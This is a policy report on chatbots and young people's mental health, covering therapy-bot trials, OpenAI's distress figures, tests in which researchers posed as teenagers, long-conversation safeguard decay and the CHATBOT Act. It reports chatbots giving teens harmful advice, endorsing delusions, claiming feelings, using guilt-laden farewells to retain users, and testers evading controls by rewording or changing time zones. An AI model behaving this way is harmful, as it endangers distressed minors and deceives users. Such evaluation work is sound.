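Some chatbots are meant to treat distress, many of them using cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which teaches people to notice and change unhelpful thoughts and habits. Researchers have tested these chatbots far more often than they have studied how ordinary chatbots affect mood, and the results are moderately encouraging.

*The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* pooled ten trials with 1,301 participants and found that the chatbots improved depression by 0.40 standard deviations. That would move an average person from the 50th percentile of symptoms to about the 34th. Across eight trials, the chatbots had no significant effect on anxiety.

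*Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion* gives similar figures for university students, about 0.4 for both depression and anxiety. Those figures come from only three or four comparisons with people who got little or no help. Two comparisons with another conversational program showed no reliable advantage, so some of the benefit may come from any structured conversation, or from expecting to feel better.

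*The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress*, a review covering adolescents and young adults, is the evidence closest to the age group in the bill. It found that chatbots helped overall, most reliably when they selected from prewritten replies. Results varied more for generative chatbots, which compose new replies as ChatGPT does.

A supervised generative chatbot can still help people with mental-health conditions. *The Digital Mirror*, a review of AI in mental-health care, describes a month-long trial by Heinz and colleagues of a chatbot built for therapy. The 210 participants had conditions such as depression and anxiety, and those given the chatbot improved more than those on a waiting list. But a waiting list is an easy comparison to beat, and the researchers monitored the conversations.

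Chatbots designed only to improve well-being may help less. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), university students with access to one became less lonely over a semester than other students did, but only by 0.03 standard deviations, a difference most students would not notice.

These trials show that talking to a machine about one's feelings is not harmful in itself, so a law that kept minors away from every chatbot could deprive some of them of useful help. But the trials don't show that ChatGPT or Character.AI is safe for a suicidal teenager. A therapy program follows a treatment plan and usually discusses only a narrow range of topics, and researchers often exclude people in crisis.

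### OpenAI's count of users in distress

In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, published in October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15 per cent of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT then had about 800 million weekly users, so this is about 1.2 million people a week. OpenAI estimated that 0.07 per cent, or about 560,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. It cautioned that because such conversations are rare, small changes in method can alter the numbers considerably.

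The 1.2 million figure measures distress among ChatGPT's users. It includes people who were suicidal before they opened ChatGPT, people whom it made worse, and people it persuaded to call a friend. To estimate harm from the figure, OpenAI would need to know how many of these people would have been suicidal that week without ChatGPT.

Many chatbot users who have suicidal thoughts would probably have had them anyway, because such thoughts are common. In a 2023 government survey cited by McBain and colleagues, 20.4 per cent of American high-school students had considered attempting suicide. A product with hundreds of millions of users will reach many suicidal people even if it has no effect on them.

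A higher count in future would not show that ChatGPT had become more dangerous. If the number of users doubled and the rate stayed the same, the count would rise to 2.4 million. Better detection would also raise it. The current figure may be too low, since some users hide their intentions. OpenAI did not publish a separate figure for minors.

The count is most useful for showing how many people even a low rate of harmful ChatGPT replies could affect. If one in a hundred of those 1.2 million people received a reply that made things worse, that would be 12,000 people a week.

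### Case reports of delusions

Psychiatrists have begun to describe patients whose delusions appeared or worsened during intense chatbot use. In one case, Pierre and colleagues (2025) treated a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis who came to believe she was communicating with her dead brother through a chatbot. Her chat logs showed that the chatbot had told her she was not crazy. But she had also been short of sleep and taking prescription stimulants, and either can contribute to psychosis.

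A review of documented cases, summarised by Nagata and colleagues, distinguishes four roles a chatbot might play. It might set off symptoms in someone who had none, strengthen symptoms that were already emerging, help build a false story over many exchanges, or become the subject of the delusion, as when a user believes it is conscious. The distinction matters in the lawsuits. Allan Brooks describes something like the first role. The California man with bipolar disorder alleges that ChatGPT deepened his delusions, which is closer to the second.

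Chat logs can show that a chatbot agreed with a delusion, but they are much weaker evidence that it started one. Heavy use can be an early symptom, since someone entering a manic episode may stay up all night typing. Nagata and colleagues report that in a survey of 1,003 young adults, those at elevated risk of psychosis had more than twice the odds of using AI intensively, but either the risk or the intensive use could have come first.

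Case reports also can't be used to calculate risk, because doctors write up striking patients and nobody knows how many people with similar vulnerabilities used the same chatbot without becoming ill. The reports are good reason to look for a problem, and a sensible psychiatrist would now ask a psychotic patient about chatbots. To learn whether chatbots have made psychosis more common, researchers would need to compare rates of new psychosis among similar people who do and do not use them.

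### How researchers read the same evidence

Elizabeth Dunn, who ran the year-long study with Folk, calls the result that chatbots may worsen loneliness "more surprising and important" than the finding that lonely people seek out AI, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*. De Freitas sees AI companions as a possible remedy for widespread loneliness because people feel relief after talking to them. But he thinks chatbots for lonely young people would need careful design and perhaps regulation, according to the Stanford Social Innovation Review.

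Their disagreement is partly about short-term versus long-term effects. A conversation with a chatbot can ease loneliness this evening and still leave a person lonelier next year if it replaces a call to a friend. Kirk's results fit that pattern for enjoyment and attachment, but not for loneliness. Zhao and colleagues go further than Dunn, suggesting that even practical uses of AI displace human contact. Their trial is stronger evidence for this than any survey could be, but the effect was small and people's moods did not improve.

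Researchers also disagree about whether to focus on average effects. A tiny average effect could mean that chatbots do almost nothing to anyone, or that they help many people a little and harm a few badly. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) describes research that points to the second possibility, since people with few social ties who sought emotional support from AI companions had lower well-being. But those people were also the most likely to have been unhappy beforehand.

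Nagata and colleagues think chatbots probably amplify existing problems more than they create new ones, and say the evidence does not establish that chatbots directly cause suicidal thoughts or behaviour. They nevertheless want regulators to require crisis detection and referral to mental-health services. That recommendation holds whether or not chatbots cause the harm, because a teenager who is already suicidal before opening a chatbot still needs a safe reply.

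## How do chatbots treat young users in distress, and have the companies' changes helped?

In August 2025, researchers posing as 13-year-olds got harmful replies from ChatGPT more than half the time. By September 2026, ChatGPT was refusing most such requests. But it still failed to refer teenagers to outside help in about a quarter of the cases where psychiatrists thought it should, and its alerts to parents were unreliable. Companion chatbots did worse than other chatbots in two peer-reviewed tests. Both tests predate Character.AI's closing of open-ended chat to minors.

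### What researchers found when they posed as teenagers

In these tests, a researcher messages a chatbot while posing as a teenager with a particular problem, and reviewers judge the replies. No real child is at risk, and the researcher can send the same messages to several chatbots. But researchers write the messages to find failures, so the share of unsafe replies in a test doesn't measure how often real teenagers get them.

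The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that monitors online platforms, published the best-known test in August 2025. Its researchers invented teenage users and sent ChatGPT 20 scripted prompts as each one, on subjects such as self-harm, eating disorders and drugs. They classed 638 of the 1,200 replies, or 53 per cent, as harmful, according to Education Week (2025). Nearly half of the harmful replies came with a follow-up message that encouraged more of the same behaviour. For the invented teenager who was harming herself, 44 per cent of replies were classed as harmful, according to *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, a review of the research.

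ChatGPT usually warned the user but then gave detailed, personalised advice anyway, according to PBS's *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide* (2025). The Raines describe the same pattern in Adam's chats. But the study's findings are out of date for ChatGPT, because OpenAI released GPT-5 in the same month as the report and has replaced it more than once since.

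Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford's Brainstorm Lab had tested companion chatbots a few months earlier. Common Sense Media's *AI Companions Decoded* (2025) lists Character.AI, Nomi and Replika among those tested and concludes that nobody under 18 should use such products. Fortune (2025) reported that testers easily drew the companions into sexual role-play and got dangerous advice from them. The companions also routinely claimed to be real and to have feelings, despite disclaimers. The tests showed that such replies were easy to get but did not measure how common they were.

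In *Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns*, Brewster, Zahedivash and colleagues (2025) measured how often chatbots respond well, testing 15 companion and 10 general-purpose chatbots from among the most visited. One researcher presented each chatbot with three invented teenagers, who disclosed suicidal thoughts, a sexual assault and drug use. Two paediatricians rated the 75 conversations without knowing which chatbot had produced them.

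| | Companion | General-purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Gave an appropriate response | 22% | 83% |
| Recognised that the teenager needed further care | 40% | 90% |
| Referred the teenager to a specific resource | 11% | 73% |
| Platform had a policy on self-harm | 47% | 100% |

The sample is small, but the gaps are too wide to be due to chance. A likely reason is that makers want their companions to stay in character and go along with the user's story. Nine of the 15 companion platforms set a minimum age of 18, so their makers could say the platforms weren't meant for teenagers. But only five had any age check, and Brewster and colleagues counted asking for a date of birth as one.

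A smaller simulation, *The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents*, had similar results. Invented teenagers put six harmful proposals, such as dropping out of school, to each of ten bots. The two companion bots endorsed 58 per cent of the proposals, a very rough figure because it represents only seven endorsements out of 12. The eight bots that acted as therapists endorsed 25 per cent. All ten bots reacted at once to explicit mentions of suicide or violence, but three did not recognise a suicidal plan when the teenager expressed it as a metaphor.

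Results also depend on the subject. *How do Artificial Intelligence chatbots respond to questions from adolescent personas* tested two chatbots with questions about weight and appearance from fictional adolescents. The chatbots mostly validated the adolescents' feelings and discouraged drastic action but, unlike a doctor, seldom asked for more information. On violence, the Center for Countering Digital Hate found that eight of ten chatbots helped users posing as teenagers plan attacks, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests*. Google and OpenAI replied that they had newer models with better safeguards.

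### Why safeguards weaken in long conversations

A chatbot's responses to a user who mentions suicide can get worse as the conversation goes on. In August 2025, the month the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training "may degrade" as a conversation grows. In its example, ChatGPT correctly offers a suicide hotline when someone first mentions intent, but many messages later gives an answer that breaks OpenAI's rules.

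OpenAI did not explain the cause in detail, but several are plausible given how language models work. A model bases each reply on the conversation so far. At the start, that is mostly the developer's instructions and one message from the user. After several hundred messages, it is nearly all the user's requests and the chatbot's replies, and the model tends to continue the pattern. Short exchanges are also easier to write and grade, so developers may train and test safeguards mainly on those. If a conversation grows longer than the model can process at once, early messages drop out, possibly including the one where the user mentioned suicide.

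In long conversations, chatbots can also miss a crisis when the signs are spread across messages. A teenager may mention sleeplessness in one message and hearing voices in another without ever saying outright that they are in crisis. A chatbot can follow its rules in every reply and still fail to connect the two.

For *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025), Common Sense Media and Stanford psychiatrists tested four general-purpose chatbots: ChatGPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a version of Meta AI based on Llama 4. The tests covered 13 mental health conditions. All four chatbots generally responded well to a single explicit statement about suicide, and did much better than earlier versions. But their performance "degraded dramatically" in longer conversations.

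In one conversation, Meta AI raised the possibility of an eating disorder but dropped it when the tester blamed an upset stomach. Gemini responded with enthusiasm to a tester who described symptoms of psychosis. Claude was better at connecting scattered hints and harder to distract, but its maker, Anthropic, does not allow users under 18. The companies have since replaced all four models.

Meta replied that the test came before "important updates". Another company objected that the testers had ignored its hotlines, break reminders and parental notifications, according to Education Week (2025). The complaint about notifications is fair, because the testers assessed only what the chatbots wrote.

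By then, OpenAI had published better figures from its own tests. The Decoder reported that an update to GPT-5 had raised the share of suicide-related replies that met OpenAI's standards from 77 to 91 per cent, and that the company put the model's reliability in long, difficult conversations at over 95 per cent. OpenAI chose the test conversations and defined a good reply, so the figures are most useful for comparing its own models. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) announced further updates meant to address a weakness Common Sense Media had described six months earlier, the failure to detect risk from hints that build up over time.

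Published tests have mostly compared short conversations with long ones. They support the claim that safeguards can weaken as a conversation goes on, but they don't show how many messages it takes. An outside test could measure this directly by sending a chatbot the same message at the start of a conversation and again after 50, 100 and 200 exchanges.

### The 2026 retests

The most thorough retest is Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens*, published in October 2026. ChatGPT for Teens is the set of filters, settings and study features that OpenAI began turning on for users aged 13 to 17 on 18 August. The testers questioned ChatGPT from teenage accounts in July and early August, then repeated the same prompts after the rollout began, more than 4,000 in all.

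ChatGPT generally did not give instructions for suicide, self-harm or disordered eating before or after the launch. It also refused all explicitly romantic or sexual role-play. Some test conversations lasted an hour, with the supposed teenager repeatedly disguising or rewording requests. These results are the best outside evidence that drift has become less dangerous in ChatGPT. They are much better than the results from August 2025, although the two groups used different prompts.

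ChatGPT was worse at referring teenagers to help. Child psychiatrists had decided in advance that 201 of the mental health prompts called for a referral.

| Share of ChatGPT's replies to those prompts | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Gave any referral (hotline, professional or general medical resource) | 77% | 74% |
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referred the user to a specific professional | 68% | 58% |
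| Suggested talking to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Used urgent language, such as advice to act immediately | 88% | 78% |

The overall drop in referrals amounts to about six prompts and means little. It is more worrying that ChatGPT named a hotline in only 77 per cent of replies about suicide and self-harm, down from 88 per cent. The share fell from 63 to 3 per cent for depression but rose from 4 to 58 per cent for drug use. ChatGPT also offered crisis resources in reply to 27 of 30 prompts about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), none of which called for them. A teenager who sees hotline numbers in replies to ordinary questions may stop reading them.

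ChatGPT's replies became shorter but harder to read, with the reading level rising from about eighth grade to nearly tenth. They also contained fewer safety questions, such as whether the user was in immediate danger. Psychiatrists still judged much of the advice clinically sound.

The new teen settings did not necessarily cause these changes. Common Sense Media acknowledges that OpenAI may have altered the underlying model between the two rounds. OpenAI disputes the result and told Fried (*Not safe for kids*, 2026) that its own larger dataset showed hotline information appearing more often for users under 18. Both findings could be right, because OpenAI's count covers all its teenage users. That count could rise if more of them discussed a crisis, even if ChatGPT named a hotline in a smaller share of those conversations.

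Common Sense Media campaigns for stricter rules and wants OpenAI to keep teenagers off ChatGPT for now, so its overall verdict deserves more caution than the counts from its tests. It says that its testing institute's funders include the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic, but that it has full editorial independence. Common Sense Media's *Youth AI Safety Institute* lists ChatGPT as an unacceptable risk and Anthropic's Claude as a moderate one. The published method at least lets readers judge the ChatGPT results for themselves.

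Chatbots built for therapy were not reliably better. Common Sense Media's *Some AI Mental Health Apps Are Actively Harmful for Teens* (2026) describes more than 3,100 exchanges with five such apps. One popular app, Wysa, failed to recognise psychiatric emergencies. Two others disappeared from app stores during the testing. But Alongside and Sonar, which schools provide, each had a trained person on the phone with the supposed teenager's guardian within 15 minutes. Both depend on staff, so their approach would be much harder to use for ChatGPT, which by OpenAI's count had over a billion weekly users in September 2026.

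### Do chatbots discourage users from leaving?

Research on companion apps best supports the sponsors' complaint about manipulative design. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas et al., 2025) analysed 1,200 farewells on six popular apps. More than a third of the time, the app replied with a message likely to keep the user there, such as an appeal to guilt or a hint that the user was about to miss something.

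In the researchers' later experiments on adults, such messages increased activity after the goodbye by up to 14 times. People stayed out of curiosity or annoyance rather than enjoyment. One of the six apps, built for well-being, did not use these tactics, so a company can build a companion without them. Nobody has shown that teenagers respond in the same way as the adults.

ChatGPT's behaviour is milder. The Common Sense Media testers sent it 168 prompts about friendship, feelings and growing up, using accounts for users aged 13 and 17. When one tester wrote that their friends thought they talked to ChatGPT too much, it acknowledged the concern but added, "You don't have to stop talking to me." It agreed to chat all night but mentioned the importance of sleep. It reliably suggested talking to a trusted adult when testers described trouble with another person, but rarely did so when the possible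 problem was the teenager's attachment to ChatGPT.

These replies were nearly identical before and after the launch of ChatGPT for Teens. OpenAI's rules for users under 18 already say that ChatGPT should not encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. This standard is sensible, but ChatGPT doesn't fully meet it. Sam Altman had called emotional overreliance "a really common thing" among young people (Ortutay, 2026, *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens, promising a more age-appropriate chatbot*).

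It is harder to say whether such replies are meant to hold users' attention. In 2025 Common Sense Media criticised chatbots for ending their answers with questions, which it saw as a way to prolong conversations. In 2026 it criticised ChatGPT for dropping questions. ChatGPT dropped most of its safety questions, such as asking a teenager "Are you safe?", but still offered to keep chatting. Counting questions would miss this difference.

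Other interruptions had a clearer commercial purpose. During a test conversation about symptoms of psychosis, ChatGPT asked the user to choose between two versions of a reply. It asked for an App Store rating an hour into another test conversation, about disordered eating. The Decoder reported that a leaked OpenAI strategy paper from January 2025 described interactions with real people as competition for ChatGPT. The paper shows that OpenAI was interested in holding users' attention, but not that it designed any particular reply to do so.

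### Advertising, rewards and children's data

The evidence on ChatGPT only partly supports the committee's claims about targeted advertising and spending. OpenAI says on its help pages that it does not show ads to teenagers, and the testers saw none on free accounts registered to 13-year-olds. But they frequently saw product recommendations with photos, prices and links to buy. A teenager with an adult account can receive ads.

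However, Common Sense Media found no ban on advertising to teenagers in OpenAI's legal documents. The settings for personalised ads and marketing were on by default in the teenage accounts it created. If OpenAI keeps its promise, those settings don't currently lead to targeted ads for users it has identified as teenagers, but they would make such ads easy to introduce.

OpenAI uses teenagers' chats to improve its models. OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* lists the setting that allows this as on by default, even for accounts linked to a parent. The parent or the teenager can turn it off. According to Common Sense Media, deleting a chat prevents future training on it but does not undo past training, a problem that also came up in Character.AI's bankruptcy.

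There is much less public evidence about rewards and notifications, or about advertising to minors by Character.AI, Meta and Google. In 2025, the FTC ordered all three to explain how they make money from engagement. Their answers would be better evidence than more test conversations, because testers can't see what a company hopes to gain from a notification.

### What the companies changed, and when

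All of these changes came after Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, and OpenAI's came after the Raines sued it.

| Date | Company | Change |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | OpenAI | Parental controls, including alerts about possible self-harm |
| November 2025 | Character.AI | End of open-ended chat for users under 18 |
| January 2026 | OpenAI | Automatic teen protections based on predicted age |
| January 2026 | Meta | Announcement that it would suspend teenagers' access to AI characters |
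| May 2026 | OpenAI | Updates to detect risk that builds up over a conversation |
| August 2026 | OpenAI | ChatGPT for Teens |
| September 2026 | OpenAI | Alerts to parents about eating disorders |

The timing suggests that the lawsuits put pressure on the companies, but press coverage and regulators were pressing them too.

### OpenAI's parental controls and alerts

ChatGPT's parental controls work only if a teenager accepts a parent's invitation to link accounts or invites the parent. The parent can then change settings such as voice mode and memory, and set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable. According to OpenAI, the parent cannot read the conversations, and either side can unlink the accounts at any time. The Decoder reported when the controls appeared that the parent is notified if the link ends.

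There appears to be no public data on how many families have linked accounts. Parents who don't know their child uses ChatGPT are probably the least likely to set up the controls, and only about half of the parents in Pew's survey thought their teenager used chatbots at all.

Some of the limits are easy to bypass. The testers got past a parent's Quiet Hours, when ChatGPT should be unavailable, by changing the device's time zone. During Study Hours, when new chats start in a tutoring mode, they could return to ordinary ChatGPT by deleting one word. OpenAI told Fried that it had deliberately made Study Hours flexible after consulting education experts and teenagers.

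The alerts matter most for a teenager in danger. If OpenAI's systems detect a high-risk conversation, the linked parent should get an email, text message or push notification. Adam Raine's parents say that software flagged 377 messages in his case and nobody contacted them, a failure that alerts are meant to prevent.

To find out what triggers an alert, the testers created more than a dozen free accounts and linked each to a parent account. Posing as teenagers, they explicitly described suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating in conversations of up to an hour. None of the parent accounts received an alert.

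OpenAI objects that alerts take about three hours to start working after accounts are linked, so many of the tests may have ended too soon. Common Sense Media found that some accounts had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer, so the delay can explain only some of the failures. The delay is also a problem for parents, who might assume that the alerts work as soon as they link an account. OpenAI mentioned the delay on its help page only after reviewing the test.

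Alerts did arrive on two accounts that testers had used for weeks. Before the launch, the testers sent 541 prompts that psychiatrists thought called for crisis help. The parent received two alerts, one three hours after the first serious disclosure and the other three days after it. After the launch, 251 such prompts produced two alerts, both within an hour. None of the alerts gave the time of the conversation. OpenAI has no reason to send an alert for every message, but an alert that arrives three days late could be useless.

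Common Sense Media infers that ChatGPT alerts parents after a long history of worrying messages rather than after a single severe one. If so, the system would miss a teenager who had used ChatGPT for homework for a year and then disclosed a crisis for the first time. But only two accounts produced alerts, and both were paid, while the new accounts were free, so account history may not be the only difference. OpenAI could settle this by publishing how many alerts it sends, how quickly it sends them, and how often they are false alarms.

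### Age prediction and break reminders

ChatGPT for Teens protects only users whom OpenAI identifies as teenagers. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, the company places users in it automatically if they give an age from 13 to 17 or if its system estimates that they are under 18. The system bases its estimate on how old the account is, when the person uses it, what they discuss and what age they gave. Adults misclassified as under 18 can prove their age through an outside verification service.

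The testers tried to trigger ChatGPT's switch to its teen version from several accounts registered to 19-year-olds. Over seven days, they sent about 1,000 prompts about middle-school homework, puberty and needing lifts from parents. ChatGPT sometimes acknowledged that the user was 13, but it didn't move any of the accounts to the teen version.

OpenAI told Fried that the system deliberately relies on several signals and can take up to two weeks. The test was therefore too short to show that age prediction fails, but it does show that a child who gives a false age can use ChatGPT for at least a week without the full protections, even after stating their real age. OpenAI says it gives such users some extra protection while it decides. According to TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards*, the company has acknowledged that its automated systems can make mistakes. Without an error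 rate, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how many children the system misses.

In October 2026 OpenAI reported that nearly half of teenagers paused or ended a chat within five minutes of a break reminder, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026). This figure doesn't show how many stopped because of the reminder, since many would have stopped anyway. To measure the effect, OpenAI would need to withhold the reminder from some teenagers at random and compare how often each group stopped.

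The reminders also seem to depend on the length of a single chat. Across nearly 2,000 prompts, the testers saw two reminders, both in chats of more than 150 messages. They saw none in three-hour sessions split across several chats. OpenAI says fewer than 2 per cent of teenagers use ChatGPT for over three hours at a stretch, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026). That could be up to almost 20,000 in every million teenage users, and they are the ones a reminder should reach.

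### Character.AI, Meta and Google

Character.AI made the most drastic change. In late October 2025 it announced a two-hour daily limit on open-ended chat for users under 18, and on 25 November it ended that chat for them entirely. Minors could still use the platform to make stories and videos with characters. The ban avoids the problem of drift because minors can't have long conversations with characters, and it doesn't require parents to set anything up.

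The change works only if Character.AI can tell which users are minors. The company said it would combine its own age-estimation model with outside verification, but independent tests of how well this works are hard to find. The 2.1 million accounts registered to minors at the time of the bankruptcy don't show whether it works, since their owners may have been using the other features or have stopped using the platform.

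Meta said in August 2025 that it was training its chatbots not to discuss suicide, self-harm or eating disorders with teenagers and to direct them to expert resources. The November test, which Meta says predates important updates, found that the chatbots did not yet do this reliably. In January 2026 Meta announced it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters until it had a new version with parental controls. The suspension did not cover its general assistant, Meta AI, which Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute rates an unacceptable risk.

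Google offers supervised versions of Gemini for teenagers and for children under 13, and Common Sense Media rates both a high risk. In the November test, Gemini encouraged the tester who described symptoms of psychosis even though parental supervision was on. Supervision evidently didn't make that reply safe, though it may let a parent turn the chatbot off.

Parents also can't turn off every Google product that answers children's questions with AI. A parent can block Gemini, but a child may still get an AI answer from Google Search. In July, Common Sense Media (2026) reported that the AI answers in Google Search repeatedly missed signs of children in crisis.

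## Would the CHATBOT Act prevent the harms alleged?

The CHATBOT Act would give parents a better chance of noticing the kind of trouble the lawsuits describe, but it would not regulate much of a chatbot's behaviour. The bill as introduced did not require a company to do anything when a minor became suicidal. The Senate Commerce Committee added duties for such cases in August 2026. Both versions protect only users whom the company knows to be minors, and by Cruz's account the company would have to warn parents of a crisis only if they had opened a family account.

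### The bill as introduced

The version of the bill referred to the Senate Commerce Committee on 28 April 2026 applies to any public website, online service or app whose primary function is to provide a chatbot. If the company knows that a user is under 13, the child needs a family account. If it knows that someone signing up is a teen, it must notify a parent directly and get verifiable consent first. If the parent later withdraws consent, the company must disable the account.

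When the law took effect, companies would also have to close the existing accounts of known minors whose parents had not met these requirements, and delete the minors' data. The family would have 90 days to ask for a copy. A family thinking of suing would need that copy, because the chats are usually its main evidence.

A teen whose parent consents but does not open a family account gets only some of the protections.

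| Protection | Family account | Teen account with consent only |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on time, rewards, notifications, purchases and unprompted messages | Parent chooses | Fixed at the most protective setting |
| Repeated notice that the chatbot is AI | Parent chooses | Fixed at the most protective setting |
| Limit on how long the chatbot remembers what the user wrote | Parent chooses | Not required |
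| Parent can read all conversations | Yes | No |
| Alert if the user tries to get round the controls | Yes | No |

The settings on a family account also start at their most protective level, but the Act does not define that level. The most protective time limit is arguably zero, which would make the account useless. Each company would have to choose a limit and be ready to defend it to the FTC.

The Senate Commerce Committee's *CHATBOT Act One Pager* (2026) presents the limits on time and memory as protection against drift. Limiting time makes sense because safeguards weaken in long conversations. Limiting memory from one day to the next keeps a chatbot from building up the same false intimacy with a teenager, but it may also erase the teenager's earlier mention of suicide. Chatbots already tend to miss a crisis when the signs are scattered. The bill leaves this choice to parents, who would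 pick from several preset levels. The Government Accountability Office would advise them, but its report would not be due until three years after the bill became law.

The advertising ban would only stop companies from using a minor's personal data to target advertisements. They could still show an advertisement in response to the minor's latest prompt. A girl who had just written that she hated her body could see an advertisement for a diet product, unless another rule prevented it.

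The National Science Foundation's study of companionship, mental health and flattery would have to examine how a chatbot's design contributes to its effects. Researchers could run experiments where feasible, and experimental evidence is the kind most lacking for teenagers. The timetable appears to contain a mistake, because the study is due within two years but the report on its findings is due within one.

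### The changes of 5 August 2026

The Senate Commerce Committee approved the bill by voice vote after replacing its text with a substitute from Cruz, Schatz and Curtis, according to the committee's announcement, *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation*. It also adopted two amendments from Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, which the announcement lists only by number.

Cruz told the committee that companies would have to make reasonable efforts to stop chatbots from showing minors obscene material or "facilitating suicidal ideation". They would also have to refer suicidal minors to crisis resources and notify the parents if the minor had a family account.

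Senator John Curtis's office describes stricter duties, which the committee took from his and Schiff's SAFE KIDS Act. The office says the bill prohibits companies from giving minors obscene material or materially helping them plan or attempt suicide. A company would also have to notify a parent as soon as feasible if a minor asked about suicide. The office does not mention reasonable efforts or a family account.

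These differences would matter in a lawsuit. Under a flat prohibition, one reply that helped a minor plan a suicide could break the law. Under a duty to make reasonable efforts, the company could answer that it had tested its safeguards properly and that they had missed this reply. The Senate Commerce Committee also used "reasonable efforts" when it announced the bill's approval, so Cruz's description is probably closer to the text.

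The committee's announcement refers to materially assisting suicide, while Cruz spoke of facilitating suicidal ideation, meaning thoughts of suicide. A chatbot that agreed with a teenager that life was hopeless might facilitate suicidal thoughts without materially assisting suicide. Much of what the families allege is encouragement of this kind.

### Juliana Peralta, aged 13

Juliana died in November 2023, less than three months after she opened her Character.AI account, according to her parents' complaint. At 13 she would have counted as a teen, so a family account would have been optional.

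If she gave her real date of birth, Character.AI knew her age. She had little reason to lie if, as Megan Garcia alleges, the company was then marketing the app as suitable for even younger children. If she claimed to be an adult, a regulator would have to show that a reasonable person in the company's position would have recognised her as a minor, perhaps from her remarks about school.

Assuming that Character.AI knew, the bill would have made its biggest difference before her first conversation. The company would have had to ask one of her parents for permission, and the parent could have refused. Even a parent who agreed would have known that the account existed. Given how quickly she allegedly became dependent, an early warning could have mattered more than any later control.

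Juliana's parents might have agreed because the app looked like harmless storytelling. Without a family account, she would then have had a time limit, and the characters could not have sent her unprompted messages, but her parents still could not have read her conversations with the character called Hero. With a family account, they could have read everything, and the company would have had to provide tools to help them make sense of a long record. Even then, the April version required alerts to parents only when a child tried to get round the controls, not when she was in crisis.

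The August version of the bill would add a referral to crisis resources and, on a family account, a warning to the child's parents. Character.AI would first have had to recognise the crisis, which is harder in role-play because a child can express despair through a story.

Neither version directly addresses the affirmation and role-play that allegedly drew Juliana away from her family. A bill that Kim and Ohio Republican Jon Husted introduced six days before the committee met would come closer. It would ban companion chatbots from emotionally manipulative or romantic interactions with minors, according to the Office of Senator Andy Kim's *Senators Kim and Husted Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect Children* (2026).

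### Adam Raine, aged 16

Adam's parents thought ChatGPT was a study tool and would probably have consented to his using it, so the consent rule alone would have done little to protect him.

The Raines allege that ChatGPT had stored Adam's age. If they are right, OpenAI would struggle to deny knowing his age, because the bill counts knowledge that the circumstances fairly imply. The timing of consent is a bigger problem. The April text requires consent before a known teen creates an account, and requires companies to deal with accounts that already exist when the law takes effect. It has no clear rule for a teenager who later signs up claiming to be an adult and then mentions being 16. A regulator could argue that the protective settings apply once the company knows, but the time for obtaining consent would have passed.

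If the Raines had consented and done nothing else, Adam would have had a fixed time limit. By March 2025 he was allegedly using ChatGPT for nearly four hours a day, so a one-hour limit would have cut his use by almost three-quarters. But his parents say that he used it for less than an hour a day in December, and that it was already giving him dangerous information in January. A time limit would probably not have prevented those earlier conversations.

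With a family account, the Raines could have read Adam's messages from December, when he first told ChatGPT about his suicidal thoughts. But they would have had to check, and parents who think a chatbot is helping with geometry have little reason to. The bill would still be a considerable change, because ChatGPT's existing parental controls do not let parents read conversations.

The crisis referrals in the August version would have added little, since OpenAI says ChatGPT directed Adam to help more than 100 times. The rule about assisting suicide comes closest to what his parents allege. A regulator enforcing it would face much the same dispute as the Raines do now, over whether Adam disguised his intentions and whether OpenAI should have recognized them anyway.

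A warning to Adam Raine's parents could have changed the most. The Raines say that OpenAI's software flagged 23 of Adam's messages for self-harm with more than 90 per cent confidence. Even a system that acted only on those messages would have had several chances to alert his parents. OpenAI now sends such alerts voluntarily, but testers found them unreliable. A legal duty would give the company a stronger reason to fix them and give the FTC grounds to act if it did not.

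By Cruz's account, though, the Raines would have received a warning only if they had opened a family account. That limit is strange because the company would already have contacted a parent to obtain consent and could use the same contact details in an emergency. According to Curtis's office, the Raines would have received the warning with or without a family account. Nobody can know whether it would have saved Adam, but it would have given his parents a chance to act, which they say they never had.

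### Users and products the bill would miss

A child who lies convincingly about their age could avoid every requirement in the April version. That version expressly does not require age verification, and companies would not have to collect new information about age. The knowledge standard partly addresses this problem, because a company could not ignore obvious signs that a user is a child. But those signs usually appear only after the child has been using the chatbot for a while.

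The consent rule also applies only when a teen creates an account or profile. The bill would not require consent for asking a chatbot questions without signing in, which some chatbots, including ChatGPT, have allowed.

ChatGPT, Character.AI and the Gemini app clearly fall within the CHATBOT Act's "primary function" limit. The chatbots and AI answers built into Snapchat, Instagram and Google Search probably don't, because those products are mainly for messaging, sharing pictures and videos, and finding web pages. Children may encounter AI there without ever choosing to use a chatbot.

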